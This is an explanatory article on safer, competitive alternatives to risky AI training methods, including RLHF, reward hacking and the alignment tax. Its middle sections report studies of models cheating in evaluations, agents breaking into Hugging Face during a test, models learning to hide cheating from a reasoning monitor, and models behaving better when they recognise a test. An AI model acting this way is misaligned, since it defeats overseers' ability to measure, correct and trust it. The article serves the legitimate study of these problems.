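# Safe and competitive alternatives to risky machine learning training methods

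## What does it mean to replace a risky training method with a safe and competitive one?

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to get AI systems to do what people want. This is difficult partly because some of the training methods that make AI systems capable may also lead them to cheat, deceive or pursue goals that nobody intended. In one research agenda, researchers look for a safer counterpart to each potentially unsafe technique (the original method), one that does the same job without the particular danger. The counterpart also has to be competitive, which means close enough to the original method in cost and resulting ability that a developer loses little by switching.

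Paul Christiano set out this agenda in essays and talks between 2015 and 2017. He finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017, then joined OpenAI, where he later ran the language model alignment team. He had moved to the Alignment Research Center by the time Filan (2021) interviewed him for a podcast on risks from AI.

### How developers train a language model

A language model starts as a neural network whose parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, are random. In pretraining, developers feed it very large amounts of text and adjust the parameters to make it better at predicting what comes next. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the result a base model and the later work of fitting it to a purpose post-training.

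Suppose we want a model to plan parties. The base model has learned a lot about cakes, venues and guest lists. But if someone types "Plan a birthday party for twenty children", it may well continue with a list of similar requests, or with the rest of a magazine article. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that base models treat an instruction as text to complete rather than a command to carry out.

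The usual remedy is supervised fine-tuning, a form of imitation learning. People write good responses to sample requests, in this case finished party plans, and developers train the model to reproduce them, so that it responds to a request for a plan by writing one. But people have to write every demonstration, and the model learns to plan parties only about as well as they do.

Reinforcement learning (RL) works by trial and error instead. The model produces several party plans, each plan gets a score, called the reward, and training makes the better-scoring kind more likely. The model is called the policy when seen as a rule that maps each situation (here, the request) to an action (the plan). The overseer is whoever or whatever judges the plans, such as the host of the party, a second model that predicts the host's opinion, or the host with an AI assistant.

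*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard version with human judges, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare responses, developers train a reward model to predict which response people will prefer, and the policy then learns to score well with the reward model. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the policy close to the model they started from. In symbols, training looks for the policy π that maximises

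E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is the request, y is the plan that the policy produces, r is the reward, and E is an average over many requests and plans. KL measures how far the policy's responses have drifted from those of the starting model π_ref, and β sets how much that drift costs. The method paid off early. On tasks that involved following instructions, people preferred the InstructGPT models, which OpenAI tuned this way in 2022, to much larger base models.

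Developers often do without human judges when a program can check the outcome. A program can check whether a party plan stays within its budget or whether a piece of code works, but not whether the children will enjoy the party. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, reports that work on reasoning and on AI agents often skips the human-preference stage and goes straight from fine-tuning to RL with checkable rewards. It also notes that RL can reinforce only attempts that the model already makes. RL therefore depends on the earlier stages, and a fault that enters in pretraining or imitation can still be there when RL begins, so the search for safer counterparts covers every stage.

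### The goal and the reasons for it

In *Scalable AI control*, a short set of slides, Christiano (2017) stated the goal as building an "aligned analog" of a "benchmark AI". The benchmark is built from whatever ingredients AI research supplies, such as computers, types of neural network, and algorithms for adjusting the networks. The slides show question marks in place of a recipe for the analog. The analog has to be aligned and nearly as efficient as the benchmark, and it has to stay that way as the ingredients improve.

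According to the slides, this is a different problem for each possible AI. An aligned version of RL, for example, would not solve the problem for pretraining. Christiano's worked example is model-free RL, in which the system learns what to do without building a model of the world to plan with. The main challenge there is to produce a good reward, and he proposed doing so by having trained agents help the human expert who oversees the next round of training.

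Christiano's Arbital essay *Scalable AI control*, which has the same title as the slides, defines AI control as the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, to the best of the systems' abilities. Researchers now call this alignment. Christiano changed his terminology too. A forum discussion, *Confused about AI research as a means of addressing AI risk*, cites his 2017 essay as "Directions and desiderata for AI control", and that essay now has "AI alignment" in its title. Today "AI control" more often refers to getting useful work safely out of systems that may not be aligned, as in *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control*.

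The Arbital essay also defines the aim more exactly, as minimising the gap between how well AI systems can contribute to human values and how well they can pursue other values. This definition requires competitiveness. A harmless system that accomplishes little leaves a large gap, because somebody else can still build a system that is very good at pursuing other values.

Christiano made the same point more bluntly in *Desiderata for AI alignment* (2017). He wrote that avoiding an unsafe AI is easy, since one can always build a spreadsheet instead, and that the only question is how much one has to give up.

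Christiano set high standards for both safety and competitiveness. An aligned system may still make mistakes, but it should never respond to a bad input by actively trying to hurt people, at least while they keep physical control of the hardware and the training process. He wanted researchers to have an argument for this that holds in the worst case, not only a record of good results so far. To be competitive, alignment should need little extra data or computation and no special engineering for each task, and it should not restrict which techniques a developer can use. Ideally, the share of resources used for alignment would shrink towards zero as systems grow more powerful.

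The replacement needs to be competitive because, according to the slides, without an efficient aligned analog there is an incentive to "skimp" on alignment, unaligned AI grows in influence, and society faces a legal and political problem. *Desiderata for AI alignment* explains the reasoning. If reliable control makes an AI system less efficient, then by default the most efficient systems will come from whoever accepts the largest risk of catastrophe. Regulation might prevent this, but Christiano thought enforcement was already very difficult within one country and expected it to be worse between countries, since a country that handicaps its own AI industry risks being overtaken by a less prudent rival. He did not think the loss of efficiency had to be zero, because society will accept some loss for the sake of alignment, and a smaller loss makes the necessary agreement easier to reach. His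 argument rests on incentives, and he offered no data on how developers actually respond to such losses.

Another of Christiano's reasons was that he expected researchers to underestimate how uncompetitive a proposal would be. It is fairly easy to tell whether a proposal is plausibly competitive, but very hard to tell how far short it will fall if it isn't. An alignment strategy that forbids some technique will clearly lose wherever that technique matters, but nobody knows in advance how much it will matter, so a researcher who settles for "probably good enough" is guessing.

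### Two methods that do not scale

Christiano used "scalability" for the requirement that the aligned version keep up as the ingredients improve. The Arbital essay illustrates this requirement with two simple methods that fail it.

In one example, a user holds a button that controls a reinforcement learner's reward. The user makes requests and presses the button when the learner succeeds, and with luck it learns to interpret the requests correctly and satisfy them. Christiano thought this approach was fine for the systems of the time, but added that none was capable enough to make it worthwhile. That has since changed, and RLHF now uses a closely related method in which a reward model provides most of the rewards.

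Problems arise when the learner becomes more capable than the user. A world-class party planner under this scheme has to produce a plan that looks good to the user, which may not be the plan that would make the best party. And since training drives the learner towards the reward itself, whatever the user actually thinks, the learner is liable to manipulate, deceive or threaten the user into pressing the button. Neither problem holds the learner back when a goal directly serves its reward. Christiano wrote that if the learner's income depended on parties, it would apply its full abilities to throwing the most profitable one. The gap in his definition is this difference between how well the learner serves the user's goals and how well it serves its own reward, and it widens as the learner improves.

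The other method is copying a human driver. An expert drives a car while a computer records the sensor readings and the expert's actions. Developers train a model to predict the expert's action from the readings, and the car then takes the action the model predicts. Christiano granted for the sake of argument that the result drives acceptably. Even so, it will never drive much better than a person. A human who expects the car in front to brake still takes hundreds of milliseconds to respond to the brake lights, and a faithful copy has the same delay. Better learning algorithms do not help, because they only make the copy more faithful.

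The button method fails on safety because it becomes less safe as learning algorithms improve, even as the learner becomes more capable. Copying stays about as safe as a human driver, but it fails on competitiveness because it falls behind any system that can react faster than a human. It is hard to fix one problem without running into the other. Christiano observed that sophisticated learning systems would probably drive better if developers specified the goal (no crashes, a smooth ride, a quick arrival) and let the system work out how to drive. But that is RL again, and someone has to specify a reward that a very capable driver cannot satisfy in some unwelcome way.

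Christiano would have been happy with a method that needed some extra work to carry over to future systems, such as one that made deployment 1% harder or took a fixed amount of work for each new problem. A method fails to scale if it depends on insights nobody has had yet, or on extra work that is large compared with the total effort in AI research.

In the Arbital essay, Christiano guessed that things would probably turn out fine without any special effort, because people would learn to build AI systems that do what they want by the time they could build systems that do anything. He studied the unfavourable cases for the same reason a car company works on safety features for a model it already expects to be reasonably safe.

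In 2017, Christiano saw no fundamental obstacle to achieving this goal, and argued that if one exists, researchers should want to understand it in detail so that institutions can prepare for it. This is reasonable, but researchers risk spending years without either meeting the standard or proving it impossible, when methods that fall short of it would have worked well enough in practice. Even if two methods each have a safer counterpart, a system that combines them may not, and real systems use several methods at once, as the language-model pipeline does. Christiano proposed getting the safer version of each method working first, then the combinations that developers seemed most likely to deploy. He conceded that some interactions would bring new problems.

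### Paying the alignment tax and reducing it

What a developer gives up is usually called the alignment tax. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the term to a talk in August 2019 by Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". The *Alignment Tax* entry on the forum LessWrong counts not only money but also developers' time, extra computation and lost performance. The entry's two extremes are a tax of zero, where nobody has any reason to deploy an unaligned system, and a tax so high that aligning the system destroys all its usefulness, which leaves a choice between an unaligned AI and none. The actual tax is presumably somewhere in between.

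Christiano distinguished between paying the tax and reducing it through research. Paying it takes companies and governments that are willing to accept the tax, and often agreements among them so that those who pay do not lose out to those who refuse. A comment written for the Alignment Newsletter, under Christiano's post *AI alignment landscape*, classifies part of AI policy work as helping to pay the tax, because better coordination makes a given tax easier to bear. The two efforts help each other, as the 2017 slides implied by making the difficulty of the political problem depend on how close the technical work had come.

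One way to reduce the tax is to advance alignable algorithms, kinds of AI that look easier to align from the start. Christiano's example in the talk was a system that draws inferences from models people understand and has beliefs about the world that people can read, unlike an opaque network that developers optimise from outside. If the readable kind is easier to align, making it more capable lowers the tax. But it has to become more capable than the opaque kind, or at least nearly as capable, and every stage of language-model training, from pretraining to RL, optimises a large and mostly opaque network.

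The other option is to make the existing algorithms alignable. Researchers accept that RL or pretraining works and look for a safe version that is nearly as efficient. Christiano's plan to pair a benchmark AI with an aligned analog takes this approach. Researchers don't have to guess which kind of AI will succeed, but they commit to aligning methods that nobody chose for their safety.

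## Which training methods are thought to be risky, and on what evidence?

Researchers worry most about reinforcement learning, because a model that learns by trial and error may find unwanted ways to score well. They have seen this many times, both during training and in finished models. Imitation learning seems safer because people can inspect the examples the model copies, but experiments in 2025 showed that a model can learn much more from its examples than a reader would find in them.

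### RL on outcomes

In RL on outcomes, the reward depends only on the final result. Suppose a model has to write a program that sorts guest lists, and its reward is the share of automated tests the program passes. The model can write a program that sorts correctly, or one that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected answers. Both programs pass all the tests, so training reinforces whichever one the model produces. The second program is an example of reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designer did not intend.

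Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe the problem as a gap between two quantities:

Δ(x, y) = r*(x, y) − r̃(x, y)

Here r* is the true quality of response y to request x by the developers' standards, and r̃ is the reward the response gets in training. A response with a large negative Δ scores much better than it deserves. Reward hacking occurs when training moves the policy towards responses that raise r̃ and lower r*. Early in training, r̃ and r* tend to rise together. Strong optimisation then pushes the policy towards unusual responses, where the reward is a poor guide to quality. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

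Wang and colleagues sort reward hacks by what the policy exploits:

- Surface features that judges tend to like, such as length, flattery or neat formatting.
- Shortcuts in the work itself, such as a guessed answer with invented reasoning to support it.
- Blind spots in the reward model, or in whichever other model does the judging.
- The environment around the task, for example by rewriting the tests or tampering with the logs.

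The number of steps in a reward hack also affects which safer counterpart could help. In single-step reward hacking, one action earns more reward than it deserves on its own. For example, a more careful overseer could catch a party plan that flatters the host and glosses over the cost.

In multi-step reward hacking, an early action earns no unusual reward but makes later rewards easier to get. For example, an agent might organise a party and be rewarded according to the guests' ratings. In the first week it drafts a feedback form that asks only about the cake. The host sees nothing wrong with the form and approves it. A month later the guests rate the cake highly, and the agent gets an excellent score even though the rest of the party was dull.

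Ordinary RL encourages such behaviour because it credits each action with the rewards that come after it. The total credit for an action at step t is

G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

where r_t is the immediate reward and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A single-step hack inflates r_t. A multi-step hack can leave r_t at its proper value and inflate the later terms. The host may therefore judge every step sensibly and still end up reinforcing the form, without ever learning why it worked.

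Exploits seem to be getting longer. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that several sources have found exploits involving more steps, and more complex ones, than before.

### How often current models cheat

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research body, tested five models on cybersecurity tasks that require finding a hidden string of characters. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as reaching a goal by an action that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. An automated monitor read each run and flagged attempts to cheat. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target, and probed the testing software for the answer.

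*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models attempted to cheat, at the following rates over 475 runs per model: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. With samples of this size, chance could explain the differences among the three OpenAI models, but probably not the gap between the highest and lowest rates. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases.

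A configuration mistake made one of AISI's tasks impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and eventually tried to get into AISI's evaluation systems by running code on an outside service. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

When asked afterwards, the models did not reliably admit to the attempts, and they described them as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, and AISI does not assume they meant to deceive.

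Other tests give quite different rates. In *Every Model Cheats*, a study for the security company Dreadnode, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of the passes. Counting only honest solutions lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. Cheating can thus make a model look considerably more capable than it is, which matters when comparing an original method with its safer counterpart.

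Newer models cheat less in at least one set of tests. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, compared with 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds figures for some older models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, while the Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%. The uncertainty is large (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5). Low rates are also not universal, as xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs.

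Gray Swan's scenarios are mostly more mundane than AISI's. In one, an agent assigned to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. The two sets of rates are therefore not directly comparable, and the difference between them does not measure progress between July and December.

There is also some reason to doubt the lowest rates. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a researcher writing as peralice (2026) describes adding one line to a task, stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. This cut the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%, but barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The size of the effect is tentative, because the research took only a couple of days and peralice chose the change of wording that looked most telling. But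 if a model behaves better when it recognises a test, published rates will understate how often it cheats elsewhere.

The most serious known case came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR investigated together with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents found a universal cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept cheats. According to noze's summary, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR reconstructed the agents' motive as wanting to understand how the scorer worked. The agents therefore seem to have attacked another company to get a better score.

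All these rates come from finished models, so they do not show on their own that RL caused the cheating. Better evidence comes from researchers who watched the cheating develop during training.

### RL with a penalty from a monitor

An obvious remedy for cheating during RL is to lower the reward whenever a monitor detects it. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and the monitor can read that reasoning too. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI tested this remedy in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025).

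"Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation" describes a reasoning model trained on coding tasks with a reward for passing tests. During training, the model learned two hacks that worked on almost any task. One made the program quit before the tests could run, with a code that signals success. The other made the testing software skip the tests. The plan to use a hack often appeared explicitly in the model's reasoning. GPT-4o, a weaker model, caught 95% of these hacks when given the reasoning and 60% when given only the actions.

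The researchers then used the monitor in training, penalising the model when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. At first, the penalised model cheated less than one trained without the penalty and solved more tasks properly. With more training, however, it learned to leave the intention out of its reasoning and kept cheating at a substantial rate, and the monitor caught almost none of this cheating.

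A simple version of the reward explains why. Say that passing the tests is worth 1 and that the monitor subtracts λ when it flags the reasoning:

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Tries honestly and fails | 0 |
| Cheats and states its plan | 1 − λ |
| Cheats without stating its plan | 1 |
| Solves the task honestly | 1 |

The penalty makes open cheating less attractive, but it doesn't distinguish hidden cheating from an honest solution. The model can do the work on an easy task, but on a task it rarely solves, hidden cheating is the more reliable way to earn the reward, even with a larger λ.

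Baker and colleagues recommended that developers avoid strong pressure of this kind on a model's reasoning, so that they can still use the reasoning to find out what the model is doing. Their experiment covered one kind of task and one kind of monitor, so it does not rule out a monitor that is much harder to fool. But it shows that the rate of detected cheating can fall because a model has become better at hiding it.

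Even without such a penalty, a model's reasoning may not mention the cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts, and found that the reasoning gave an explicit rationale in 72% of reward hacking cases. AISI found that its models often did not reason about the cheating. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much reasoning to write, rarely wrote any for the action in question.

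### Imitation learning

A model that imitates people has no reward to hack, but it may generalise from their demonstrations in a way that nobody intended.

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with security holes without mentioning them. The examples contained nothing about ethics, people or AI. The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as proposing that AI should enslave humanity or giving dangerous advice to someone who was bored. The original GPT-4o never gave misaligned answers to these questions. On a broader set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 6% of the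 time.

Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. So the insecure code alone was not enough to cause the effect. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly give insecure code to an unsuspecting user, and to have applied that to other subjects.

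*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes artificial tasks in which the prompt explains how the reward works and lists the commands a model may use. Fine-tuning models on examples of cheating that does little harm led them to cheat on other tasks. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in RL, where models that learned to cheat went on to misbehave more widely.

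In these cases a careful reader could at least have found the bad examples. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) tested a case where a reader could not. They instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out everything except numbers and fine-tuned a student, another copy of the same starting model, on what was left. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

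They repeated the experiment with a misaligned teacher fine-tuned on insecure code, and this time also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions close to 10% of the time, while students of ordinary teachers almost never did.

The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and the student came from different starting models, which suggests that the numbers carry no hidden message that any reader could decode. In support of this, Cloud and colleagues proved a result about a student that starts with the same parameters as the teacher had. If the teacher has moved only slightly from those parameters, one small step of training on any of its outputs cannot move the student away from the teacher, and will generally move it closer.

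Developers often train one model on the outputs of another, and several of the proposed safer alternatives depend on this. Developers who use these alternatives need to inspect the training examples and also know that the model that produced them is sound. Pretraining is imitation on a much larger scale, and text about AI in the pretraining data may affect how models behave.

### Are these ordinary, fixable bugs?

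A more relaxed view is that these are all ordinary engineering faults, which developers will fix as they find them. NIST, the US standards agency, describes reward hacking as something developers have to prevent by designing training tasks carefully.

AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more, and concluded that the details of training, including alignment training, have a large influence. If so, developers can influence how much their models cheat by changing those details. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple hardening of the test environment cut cheating by 5.7 percentage points (87.7%), from about 6.5% to 0.8%, with no loss of task success. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was flagged about half as often as its model Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour.

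The problems with imitation can also be reduced or avoided. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Miles Wang, Tom Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to realign a model with emergent misalignment. Developers worried about subliminal learning can use a teacher with a different starting model from the student's.

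So far, the fixes have been only partial. Kouremetis told models not to cheat, then added a list of banned actions and a warning that cheating would mean automatic failure. The cheating rate dropped from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight of the 22 models still passed some tasks by cheating, four cheated more under some of the new instructions, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure. Thaman found that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. His explanation is that current training suppresses cheating only while models can still find an honest solution.

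Catching individual cheats may not contain reward hacking either, now that agents work in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. When the agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents also copied a cheat labelled "rejected". On a new problem with no shared record, the share that cheated again was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had not.

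Wang, Tian and colleagues argue that any workable reward compresses a complicated aim into a score, so some bad responses will always score as well as good ones, and a more capable policy is better at finding them. They therefore reject the idea that reward hacking is a simple bug. This is a hypothesis, and AISI found no clear trend with capability, which counts somewhat against the hypothesis in its simplest form.

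The evidence supports the relaxed view fairly well for known hacks on tasks where people can check the work. It is much weaker for tasks that are too hard to do honestly or too hard to check, which are the main focus of Christiano's agenda. A fall in measured cheating is also less informative now that some models behave differently when tested and training can teach them to conceal what they do.

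### The methods and their proposed counterparts

Researchers have proposed a different counterpart for each of these problems, and some methods have more than one.

| Original method | Worry | Proposed safer counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| RL on outcomes, single-step hacks | The model earns rewards for work that only looks good | RL with an overseer that has AI assistants to help it judge the work |
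| RL on outcomes, multi-step hacks | The model sets up later rewards by steps whose purpose nobody sees | Myopic optimisation, which trains each action only on the overseer's immediate judgement of it |
| RL with an imperfect reward | Cheating in training leads to wider misbehaviour | Training that allows for some cheating but contains its side effects |
| RL with a penalty from a monitor | The model hides its cheating | RL that leaves the reasoning free of penalties, with the monitor used only for detection |
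| Imitation learning | The model picks up unwanted traits, or does no better than its demonstrators | Imitation of a trusted overseer whose abilities grow with help from AI |
| Pretraining | The model absorbs bad behaviour from the text | Pretraining on filtered or specially written text |
| Training a system to act | The system pursues goals that nobody intended | A system that only makes predictions |

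## How is competitiveness measured?

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) divides competitiveness into training competitiveness and performance competitiveness. A method is training competitive if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could commit the resources it requires without losing that lead. It is performance competitive if the finished system could do the jobs that people want advanced AI to do.

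Training cost and model ability are separate measures of competitiveness, although developers can usually buy more ability with more training. Most training setups eventually stop improving, so more spending cannot always make a less able model match a more able one. Developers also pay for training only once, whereas a less able model is a disadvantage every time someone uses it.

*Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) divides competitiveness into performance, cost and date, or how soon the system is ready. Which matters most depends on how AI develops. If the first system past some threshold improves itself very rapidly, a project that finishes 100 days late loses, even if its system is twice as capable at half the price. If AI transforms the economy over several decades, date hardly matters, and cost and performance determine which systems are competitive.

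### Eleven proposals on four criteria

Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, judged eleven proposals on both kinds of competitiveness and on two kinds of alignment. Outer alignment means that people would like a model that really pursued the objective developers train it on. Inner alignment means that training produces a model that pursues this objective and not some other goal. Suppose developers reward a party-planning model for the guests' ratings. Outer alignment fails if the surest way to a high rating is to bribe the guests. Inner alignment fails if the ratings are sound but the model learns to spend as much as possible because expensive parties happened to do well in training.

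Hubinger gave his judgements in words, without scores or a ranking, and most of them depend on open questions. His views on the competitiveness of five proposals were roughly these:

| Proposal | Cost of training | Ability of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate a human who has AI assistants | Probably competitive for thinking tasks, less so for fine motor control | Depends on whether people can break hard problems into easier ones |
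| Maximise the approval of such a human | Perhaps more efficient, as judging is often easier than doing | May include ideas no human would have, or ideas that only sound good |
| Have two copies of a model debate before a human judge | Similar self-play worked well in games, but the need for human judges limits the data | Very high in theory, if the debaters are strong enough |
| Microscope AI, where people study what a predictive model has learned | Prediction is cheap to train, but extracting the knowledge may not be | Better-informed people, but no AI agents |
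| STEM AI, which learns only science, engineering and mathematics | Depends on how hard these subjects are for machine learning | Possibly great benefits, but no help with aligning other AI |

Seven of the eleven proposals share a basic structure. AI systems help a human oversee training, by assisting the human or by debating each other, and somebody also inspects the model for deception or other dangerous behaviour. The assisted oversight is meant to address outer alignment, and the inspection is meant to address inner alignment. In five of the seven, the inspection is part of training, so the model learns to pass it. Hubinger thought this might prevent deception but saw a risk that models would learn to pass without being safe. Baker and colleagues later found something similar when they trained a model against a monitor.

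Inspection affects competitiveness too. A method that rarely produces a model that passes is an expensive method, however cheap each training run is.

Three of the remaining proposals, including microscope AI and STEM AI, gain safety by restricting what the system does. Their main weakness is performance, because a restricted system may not do the work developers want from advanced AI.

### Two ways to put a number on the tax

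The usual measure of lost ability is the score before safety training minus the score after. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write it as

Δ_tax = Φ(θ_pre) − Φ(θ_safe)

where θ_pre and θ_safe are the model's parameters before and after safety training, and Φ is the score on a set of general tests. A negative tax means that the model improved. *SAVeR²* (2026), a paper from November, measures the loss of reasoning ability in the same way. This definition suits safety training that developers add at the end. For a counterpart that replaces the original method altogether, the equivalent is to train one model by each method, on the same budget, and subtract one score from the other.

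Jan Leike, who worked on InstructGPT, proposed an alternative in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. He asked how much extra computation people would have to spend when running the aligned model to get the lost score back. If they always need two attempts where one used to be enough, the tax is 100%. (His other example, four attempts on a tenth of the tasks, comes to 40% in the essay, but only three of the four attempts are extra, so it should be 30%.)

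The two measures can rank methods differently. Suppose the original method produces a model that writes an acceptable party plan for 80 out of 100 requests, and a program can check whether a plan is acceptable. Two safer methods produce models that cost the same per attempt. Method A's model succeeds on 70 requests, and its failures are mostly careless mistakes, so another attempt at a failed request succeeds 70% of the time. Method B's model succeeds on 76, but it nearly always refuses requests that involve a bonfire, and another attempt at a failed request succeeds only 10% of the time.

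| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests solved at the first attempt | 70 | 76 |
| Tax as lost score | 80 − 70 = 10 points | 80 − 76 = 4 points |
| Extra attempts needed to reach 80 | 10 / 0.7 ≈ 14 | 4 / 0.1 = 40 |
| Tax as extra computation | about 14% | 40% |

Method B has the lower tax when measured by score, but Method A has the lower tax when measured by computation. The score matters more to a user who gets only one attempt, while computation matters more to one who can easily retry. Leike's measure also depends on someone being able to recognise a success, because a second attempt doesn't help if nobody can tell which of two plans is better.

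The acceptable tax depends on what the AI system is for. Leike thought that even 10% might be prohibitive for a company selling access to a model, because customers can easily switch. He was much less worried about the tax on systems that do alignment research, since they don't compete for customers. If their work would cost 1% as much as developing the next model, a tax of 1,000% would raise that to only 11%.

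### What researchers have measured

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits the first study of the tax to Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They used a very light form of alignment, putting 14 sample conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant before each request. This made small models worse on two sets of programming tasks but improved the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. It slightly lowered scores at every size on a language test called Lambada, though the formatting of the test had a much bigger effect than the conversations. Askell and colleagues warned that more intensive alignment might still reduce performance.

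Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, measured the alignment tax of RLHF when they trained GPT-3 to become InstructGPT. RLHF made the model worse on some standard language tests. They recovered most of the loss by mixing in pretraining updates, which train the model to predict ordinary text, during RLHF. This worked better than increasing β, which sets the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The resulting model still did worse than GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests, but better on a test of common sense.

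InstructGPT's extra training took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, about 1.6% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. (A petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a thousand trillion operations a second.) This leaves out the work of the people who wrote and compared responses, and the researchers' time. Leike's rough guess was that the whole development cost was 5–20% of GPT-3's. On requests that customers actually sent, the alignment tax was negative, since people preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time.

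The result for reasoning models was less encouraging. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model, already trained to reason, on 1,000 examples of refusing harmful questions. It tested two kinds of example, one with a short fixed thought before the refusal and one with long reasoning. Accuracy here is the average over three tests of mathematics and science.

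| Model | Accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After further training on short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After further training on refusals with long reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on the short refusals made the model safe but lowered its accuracy by more than reasoning training had raised it. The long refusals lowered accuracy by 7 points, and nearly a third of the answers were still harmful. With another model, LIMO32B, the long refusals lowered accuracy on the science test by 8 points and did not reduce harmful answers. Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seems unavoidable when developers train for reasoning first and safety afterwards. However, their safety training was crude. It consisted of a few passes over a small set of refusals and included nothing to protect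 the model's other abilities.

Sun and colleagues tried to provide that protection. Each step of safety training moves the model's parameters in some direction, g. The researchers also work out, from a few hundred examples of general tasks, the directions u₁, u₂, … that most affect performance on those tasks. They then remove the part of g that lies along these directions:

g̃ = g − Σ ⟨g, u_j⟩ u_j

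The model is updated with the step g̃ instead, which improves safety as quickly as possible without, to a first approximation, affecting performance on the general tasks. The approximation only holds for small changes, so the directions are recalculated regularly during training.

On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, they compared this projection with ordinary safety fine-tuning and with mixing in general data:

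| Method | Resisting harmful requests | Following instructions | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 44.8 | 64.3 | none |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 90.5 | 57.3 | 1 h 49 min |
| Fine-tuning with general data mixed in | 70.4 | 53.4 | 4 h 5 min |
| Fine-tuning with projection | 87.4 | 63.0 | 2 h 56 min |

Projection cut the loss in instruction following from 7 points to about 1, but it lowered safety by 3 points and increased training time by about 60%. In Hubinger's terms, it gives up some training competitiveness to gain performance competitiveness. Mixing in data had worked well for InstructGPT but did badly here, although the data was of a different kind.

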